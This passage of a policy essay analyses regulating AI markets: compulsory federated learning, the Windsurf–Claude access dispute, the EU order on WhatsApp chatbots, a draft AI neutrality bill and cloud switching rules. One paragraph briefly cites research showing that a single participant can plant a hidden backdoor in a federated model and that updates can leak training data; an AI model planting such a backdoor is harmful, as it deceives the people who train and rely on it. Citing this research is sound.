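Much of this has happened without a rule, since Google, DeepSeek and others accept requests in OpenAI's format. The Supreme Court also helped in *Google v. Oracle* (2021), which the article cites, by holding that Google's copying of parts of the Java programming interface was fair use. But models that accept the same requests may answer them differently, so developers have to retest their instructions on each new model. Customers who have adapted a closed model usually cannot take the adapted version elsewhere.

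### Compulsory federated learning

Narechania and Sitaraman's most ambitious idea is to make competitors share what their models learn from customers. They would do it through federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without pooling their data:

1. A coordinator sends every company the same model.
2. Each company trains its copy on its own customers' data, which never leaves its computers.
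3. Each company sends back only the resulting changes to the model's weights.
4. The coordinator averages the changes, usually counting companies with more data more heavily, and sends out the improved model for another round.

Suppose one company has 900 records and its training raises a weight by 0.2, while another has 100 records and its training lowers the same weight by 0.4. The shared weight rises by 0.14, the average of the two changes weighted by number of records. Both companies receive the result, so the larger one no longer keeps the benefit of its data to itself.

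Federated learning works well in some settings. Pati and colleagues (2022), in *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, trained a model on brain scans from 6,314 patients at 71 sites. Compared with a model trained on public data, it was 33% better at outlining the part of a tumour that surgeons target. But those sites had volunteered and had little to lose if another site's diagnoses improved.

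Large language models are harder because the updates are enormous. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and in ordinary training the computers exchange updates at every step. This obstacle is shrinking. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard and colleagues (2023) matched ordinary training using eight separate groups of computers that communicated 500 times less, though only with small models. In 2024 Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train a model with 10 billion parameters across three continents.

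Privacy is a harder problem to solve. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) showed in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* that somebody who sees an update can sometimes reconstruct the images or text that produced it. Companies can add random noise to their updates, which makes the model less accurate, or encrypt them so that the coordinator sees only the total. But encryption makes sabotage harder to detect. Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2020) found in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that a single participant could plant hidden behaviour in the shared model.

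Forcing companies to share data would make these problems worse, because competitors have reasons to spy on each other and to contribute their least useful data. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that companies might also have to share their tools for filtering out personal information, and they concede that it is hard to anonymise data reliably. The rule makes most sense in narrow fields where data is scarce, such as medical imaging.

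### How the article differs from the brief

The 2023 brief is worded more firmly than the article that followed. In the brief, Sitaraman and Narechania write that cloud companies "should be required" to treat the businesses that depend on them equally, but in the article only that they "could" do so. In the brief, they also write that separation "would likely" encourage innovation in cloud services, but in the article only that it "could". The common API and Sky Computing appear only in the article.

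The brief includes a fourth tool, licensing, which the article drops from its list. Sitaraman and Narechania suggested that developers of certain models might need a licence showing that the models were safe and effective, much as medical software needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration. Cloud companies might have to "know their customers", as banks do, and applications might have to register with the model or cloud they use so that regulators could trace harm to its source.

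They also thought that limits on entry might prevent wasteful spending on models. That suggestion looks worse now, since newcomers such as DeepSeek have done much to keep the model market competitive. It also conflicts with the other tools, which are mostly meant to let more firms in. The article retains only a passing remark that governments could license users of cloud services or models, and they admit in a footnote that compliance might keep new firms out.

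In both works, Narechania and Sitaraman recommend public options, such as a government-run cloud, to complement these rules, and in the article they add user-owned cooperatives.

Narechania and Sitaraman leave open the choice between common law, agency rules and statutes, but that choice would affect which tools are practical. Judges could perhaps impose a duty to serve customers on reasonable terms, as they did with the early common carriers. They could hardly run a schedule of rates or design a system of shared training. Those tasks would need an agency and very probably a new statute.

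### The 2023 poll

The brief came out on 10 October 2023 together with a poll from Sitaraman's research centre. According to Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Americans want Antimonopoly AI Regulations, Public AI Capacity* (2023), the polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,006 American adults from 8 to 11 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. In the survey, 76% agreed that "big tech companies should be regulated as public utilities", including 73% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats.

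The survey's wording encouraged that answer. SSRS first told respondents that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had "captured the market for processing power". It then said utility regulation would mean equal access for small businesses and transparent, uniform prices, and gave no argument against it. In Economic Security Project's *New Poll* (2023), the press release for the survey, Sitaraman said Americans are concerned when they learn how much of the industry a few companies control.

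The question about breaking up the big AI companies included the companies' argument that they can provide better services with more control, and 68% still supported a break-up. An objection made more difference to support for a team of government AI experts, which 77% favoured when SSRS first asked. When SSRS added the argument that government is already too big and should use contractors, 62% preferred government experts, and the figure among Republicans fell from 65% to 44%. Support for utility rules might fall similarly once companies campaigned against them.

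More recent polls have found continued support for regulation, but their published results do not cover utility rules. In the 2023 survey, 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats wanted a federal agency to regulate the use of AI. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) reports another Vanderbilt poll, in which 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favoured regulating AI, though the two polls may have worded the question differently. Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026) reports a survey in which seven in ten Americans said big technology companies and their chief executives have too much power. The Little Tech Association, whose founding members include Replit and Yelp, commissioned that survey.

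## Model access disputes, draft neutrality rules and cloud switching, 2025 and 2026

### Windsurf loses Claude

Windsurf sells a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. In early 2025 the assistant relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic had begun selling its own coding assistant, Claude Code. In April news outlets reported that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, was in talks to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. In early May Bloomberg reported that OpenAI and Windsurf had agreed to the deal.

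About a month later, with less than a week's notice, Anthropic withdrew nearly all the capacity it sold directly to Windsurf for Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Windsurf replied that it had always been willing to pay and that such conduct would harm many other companies, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the takeover reports were the main reason, since "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He added that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for lasting partners. He named Cursor, a competitor of Windsurf, as one of them, according to VentureBeat's *Remaining Windsurf team and tech acquired by Cognition, makers of Devin*.

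Windsurf could still buy some Claude capacity from other companies that host the model, though not enough. Programmers with their own Anthropic accounts could also keep using Claude inside Windsurf's editor. So Anthropic was still serving some of the same people for the same work, which suggests the shortage was not the whole explanation. Windsurf stopped offering the affected models directly to free and trial users and cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter.

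The dispute lasted about six weeks. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through, partly because Windsurf worried about how OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft would affect Windsurf's product. On 11 July Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other senior staff in a $2.4 billion deal. Three days later the coding start-up Cognition announced that it was buying the rest of the company and that Windsurf would have "full access to the latest Claude models" (SiliconANGLE's *AI coding assistant startup Cognition acquires rival Windsurf* (2025)). By late July Windsurf's paying subscribers could use Claude Sonnet 4 directly, according to TechTalks' *Windsurf navigates AI's model-application war with Devin, renewed Anthropic pact* (2025).

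The cost of the cut-off to Windsurf is hard to estimate. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) gives the company's annualised revenue as $100 million in April, and Cognition put it at $82 million in July. But Windsurf also lost a buyer and its founders in those months, and the two companies may have counted revenue differently.

In January 2026 Anthropic went further and blocked a customer's customer when it stopped developers at xAI, the maker of the Grok models, from using Claude through Cursor. By May Anthropic was renting computing capacity from SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, because Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth and grew closer to eightyfold (The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*). SpaceX had meanwhile signalled that it would probably buy Cursor, according to Ramzanali and Wheeler's *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (2026). The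 purchase would put Cursor, Kaplan's example of a lasting partner, in much the same position as Windsurf a year earlier.

### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

Meta offers its own AI assistant in its messaging service, WhatsApp. In 2025 it changed its terms for business customers to bar other companies from offering assistants there. The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation, and Meta offered in response to readmit rivals for a fee. Teresa Ribera, who oversees competition policy at the Commission, said the fee was too high for competitors to sustain.

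On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to give rival AI chatbots free access to WhatsApp within five working days (The Straits Times, *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free*, 2026). The order lasts until June 2029 or the end of the investigation, and Meta risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys (Chan, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, 2026). Meta said it would appeal, and complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get for free a product that many European businesses pay for.

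That complaint is somewhat persuasive under a nondiscrimination rule, under which a chatbot company would normally pay what other businesses pay for the same service. But the Commission restored the conditions that had applied before the ban, which already included free service messages, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The Commission also rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical strain justified keeping them out.

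The case is a partial answer to the complaint that antitrust law works too slowly, because the Commission acted before finishing its investigation. But the Commission seldom uses that power, and rivals still waited until June 2026 for relief from terms that Meta had rewritten in 2025. An American plaintiff would also have to overcome *Trinko* and *linkLine*, which leave little room for a duty to supply competitors.

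### A model bill for AI neutrality

In January 2026, Asad Ramzanali and Akhil Rajan drafted a law based on the idea of equal service in a report for Sitaraman's research centre, the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator. They cite Narechania and Sitaraman's article and thank both for comments, but they wrote the bill themselves.

The bill's main clause adapts section 202 of the Communications Act. It bars a company that offers a foundation model, a general model that others can adapt to many tasks, from discriminating unjustly or unreasonably among "similarly situated" customers. Ramzanali and Rajan say this protects access, latency (the delay before a model answers), cost and quality of service. The bill spells out several of these, including limits on how many requests a customer can send and how soon it gets new versions. The provider's own applications count as customers, as do companies that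 it invests in or that invest in it.

Providers could still sell faster service at a higher price, but they would have to treat customers equally within each tier, as the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI* explains. A provider might try to design a tier that only its own product could use, though a further ban on "undue or unreasonable preference" would probably prohibit obvious cases.

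The bill also forbids four more specific practices:

- bundling a model with products that customers do not need in order to use it;
- favouring affiliated companies when computing power is scarce;
- charging customers for switching models or using several at once;
- using private business information from a customer's application to compete with it.

Providers would have to publish their policies on service quality and refusals, along with all their prices and discounts. Publishing prices and discounts could weaken price competition in an industry with few sellers, as it did among Danish concrete makers.

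The bill's coverage is too broad. It sets no minimum size, so a small laboratory selling access to one model would have the same duties as Google. It defines a foundation model as a component that uses "computational, statistical, or machine-learning techniques" to turn inputs into outputs, which would include a spam filter. Ramzanali and Rajan use the usual, narrower definition in the body of their report, and Congress would do better to adopt that one.

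"Similarly situated" is not defined. Under section 202, courts have asked whether two services are alike, whether their terms differ, and whether the carrier can justify the difference. Two coding-assistant companies that buy the same number of tokens at the same times of day look alike under that test, but they may not if one verifies its users and the other allows anonymous use.

The bill would not require providers to serve companies controlled by foreign adversaries or subject to sanctions, or to disobey a law or court order. An exception for fraud and security has a drafting error. Read literally, it says providers need not "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity", but Ramzanali and Rajan presumably meant that the bill would not stop providers from doing so. Ramzanali and Rajan leave open who would enforce the bill. Congress could choose the Federal Trade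 Commission (FTC), the FCC or a new regulator, and could also let states and injured companies sue.

### Would the bill have helped Windsurf?

Ramzanali and Rajan say that Anthropic could not have cut Windsurf off under their rule. They are probably right that Kaplan's main reason would not have justified it, since a rumoured change of owner does not alter the cost of serving a customer. Anthropic could reply that a company owned by OpenAI might pass Claude's answers to OpenAI for training, but it could address that risk by banning all customers from training rival models on Claude's answers and cutting off those who broke the ban.

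The shortage of computing power is a better defence. Suppose Anthropic has 100 units of capacity, Claude Code needs 60, Cursor 40 and Windsurf 30. If Anthropic drops Windsurf, it can serve the other two in full. If it divides capacity in proportion to need, Claude Code gets 46 units, Cursor 31 and Windsurf 23. The bill would rule out dropping Windsurf because that favours Anthropic's own product, Claude Code. The bill is less clear on whether Anthropic could favour Cursor over Windsurf, since it owns neither. A three-year contract might justify serving Cursor first, but a guess about which customer will stay loyal probably would not.

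A similar conflict has arisen in cloud computing. Ramzanali and Rajan note that the FTC found a large cloud company had given a start-up lower priority for its leading chips to serve a model developer it had partnered with.

Enforcement would have been too slow to help Windsurf, which had less than a week to prepare. An agency would hardly have finished investigating before the dispute ended. The rule might still have deterred Anthropic, especially since Kaplan explained the decision so openly. A minimum notice period, which the bill lacks, would have been simpler to enforce and might have helped more.

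Windsurf could also turn to Gemini, so customers may not need this protection when several companies sell good models. Ramzanali and Rajan respond with the idea of a "serial monopoly", in which companies take turns in the lead and each has market power for a few months. A few months can matter a great deal to a start-up, and some frustrated Windsurf users did leave. Still, a temporary lead is a weaker reason for permanent regulation than a railroad's lasting dominance.

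### Sitaraman's test for a utility

By 2026 the idea of AI as a utility had spread well beyond law reviews. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of a future in which people buy intelligence like electricity or water. In his October essay, Sitaraman considered separately which layers of AI warrant regulation and which tools suit each layer.

His criteria, which also identified the old common carriers, are that others need the service as an input and that competition is weak. Because utilities sell services rather than goods, customers cannot trade what they buy among themselves, which gives the provider power over them. He lists economies of scale and high switching costs among the features that can weaken competition, along with services that become more valuable as more people use them and the need for firms in the same business to connect with each other, as postal services do across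 borders.

Cloud computing fits this description well. A closed model sold through an API is also a service and an input, though the strength of competition among models is disputed. An open model is more like a good, because its developer cannot take it back once a customer has downloaded it. Chips are also goods, and buyers can resell them, so they fit the criteria less well than the 2024 article's proposals for chipmakers suggest. None of this is decisive, because Sitaraman treats the criteria as family resemblances.

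He also argues that utility law has simultaneously helped industries build reliable networks at scale, prevented unfair dealing between businesses, and pursued social goals such as universal access. Lawmakers therefore chose different tools for different industries.

Sitaraman's research centre, the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, has proposed specific combinations of regulatory tools for AI, which its *Governing Artificial Intelligence* summarises. Ramzanali's *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) recommends structural separation, neutrality and interoperability rules for cloud companies, and designating them as critical infrastructure. *After the AI Crash* (March 2026) is a plan for Congress if the AI investment boom collapses. It includes turning stranded data centres into a public cloud, limiting financial engineering, protecting workers, and adopting utility-style regulation and a "Glass-Steagall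 for AI", named after the 1933 law that separated commercial from investment banking.

In early December 2026, Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle, proposed a framework for separating AI infrastructure from AI systems, according to *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026). It would also require federal charters and safety testing, much like the licences that Sitaraman and Narechania suggested in 2023 and then dropped.

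### Leaving a cloud

Governments have gone further with interoperability than with separation. The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives cloud customers a right to switch providers. A provider can require at most two months' notice and must then normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for switching, including for taking data out. Companies that sell basic computing and storage must help customers achieve comparable results on the new cloud, and providers of more specialised software must offer open interfaces.

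Britain's Competition and Markets Authority finished investigating the cloud market in July 2025. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of British spending on basic cloud infrastructure and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider in a year. The low switching rate does not prove lock-in by itself, because satisfied customers also stay. But the inquiry also identified technical barriers, egress fees and Microsoft's software licensing as obstacles to competition. It recommended that the authority consider using its newer powers over digital markets against Amazon and Microsoft.

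Amazon, Microsoft and Google began waiving egress fees for departing customers in 2024, ahead of the European rules. *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive* (Hogg and Bulla, 2026) argues that the waivers made almost no practical difference. It cites a report for the European Commission that put the one-time cost of transferring data at less than 1% of a customer's yearly cloud spending. A company that spends $10 million a year would save less than $100,000. Running both clouds for three months during the move could cost it about $2.5 million, and it would also have to reconfigure its data and pay for some software twice. The waivers require a complete exit within a fixed period, while most companies move slowly and take only part of their work elsewhere.

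Hogg and Bulla's argument is persuasive for customers who leave a cloud provider for good, but it applies less well to Sky Computing, where a customer continually moves data between clouds and would pay egress fees each time. Exit waivers do not help such a customer. The Data Act helps somewhat by limiting the fees for using several clouds in parallel to the provider's costs, but it does not abolish them.

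They would rather have lawmakers look at bundling. Cloud companies run marketplaces for other firms' software and give customers bigger discounts the more they buy there, which also pressures software firms to host their products on that cloud. Microsoft's database and office software costs more on Amazon's or Google's cloud than on Microsoft's, and gets fewer security updates there. Models could become part of these bundles, although OpenAI's recent expansion beyond Microsoft's cloud moves in the other direction.

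Telephone number portability made switching carriers much easier because a number worked the same way on any network. A right to take data out of a cloud helps less, because data is only one part of what a company has built there and most of the work of switching remains.

### Can a neutral provider refuse dangerous uses?

A duty to serve could prevent a model developer from turning away customers it considers dangerous. The bill's general clause, however, forbids only unjust or unreasonable discrimination, so a uniform usage policy should usually satisfy it. For instance, a developer could refuse to help anyone design a biological weapon if it applied the same policy to its own applications.

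Security research is a harder case, because the same request can come from someone repairing a system or someone attacking it. A developer may want to give its most capable hacking tools only to customers it has checked. This should also be lawful as long as any company can apply and the checks are the same for all, because checked and unchecked customers are in different circumstances.

A uniformly worded policy can still discriminate. A ban on "automated coding at large scale" might sound like a safety measure but shut out every competitor of the developer's own coding assistant. A regulator would have to ask whether the policy addressed a real danger and whether the developer's own product complied with it. That would take technical expertise, and detailed public rules could help attackers evade them. The developer would need to be able to suspend a suspected attacker at once and justify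 the decision afterwards, so the bill's faulty security exception needs correcting.

### Speech, investment and authority

American companies could also argue that a duty to serve violates the First Amendment by compelling them to speak. In *Turner* (1997) the Supreme Court upheld a law that made cable companies carry local television stations. In 2016 the D.C. Circuit rejected a free-speech challenge to network neutrality rules because broadband companies merely carry other people's messages. A model generates its own answers, so its developer has a better argument than a telephone company. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court indicated that a social network's choices about what to show in its feed can be protected expression. But in 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

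A neutrality rule about access and price is fairly safe on this point because it does not dictate a model's output. Anthropic would only have to offer Windsurf the same Claude it offers Cursor. A rule against self-preferencing in a model's answers, such as Bing recommending a Microsoft video game, would be much more vulnerable.

The bill's effect on investment is uncertain. The closest evidence comes from broadband, where neutrality rules also restricted discrimination without setting prices. *Net neutrality and high-speed broadband networks* (Briglauer and colleagues, 2023) found that such rules reduced investment in fibre by 22–25% in a panel of OECD countries. *Testing the economics of the net neutrality debate* (Hooton, 2020) found no effect in the United States. Under the bill, model developers could still set their own prices but could no longer reserve a better service for their own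 applications. Some might respond by not selling their best model to anyone else. It is unclear whether the bill would prevent this, since it regulates models that a company "offers".

Ramzanali and Wheeler instead emphasize that some investment in applications may never happen if a supplier can shut down a successful one. Wheeler chaired the FCC when it adopted its 2015 neutrality rules. Nobody has measured this lost investment for AI, and one six-week dispute is thin evidence of it.

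No American agency has clear authority to impose these rules. After the network neutrality ruling, the FCC is a poor candidate without a new statute. The FTC could try to write a rule under its power over unfair methods of competition, but Ramzanali and Rajan expect that to end in litigation and prefer an act of Congress. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue that the government keeps stretching laws written for other industries and that Congress should create a new expert agency instead. The European Commission has more power, as its action against Meta showed. The EU's Digital Markets Act sets access rules for large platforms in advance, but the Commission has decided not to extend it to generative AI.
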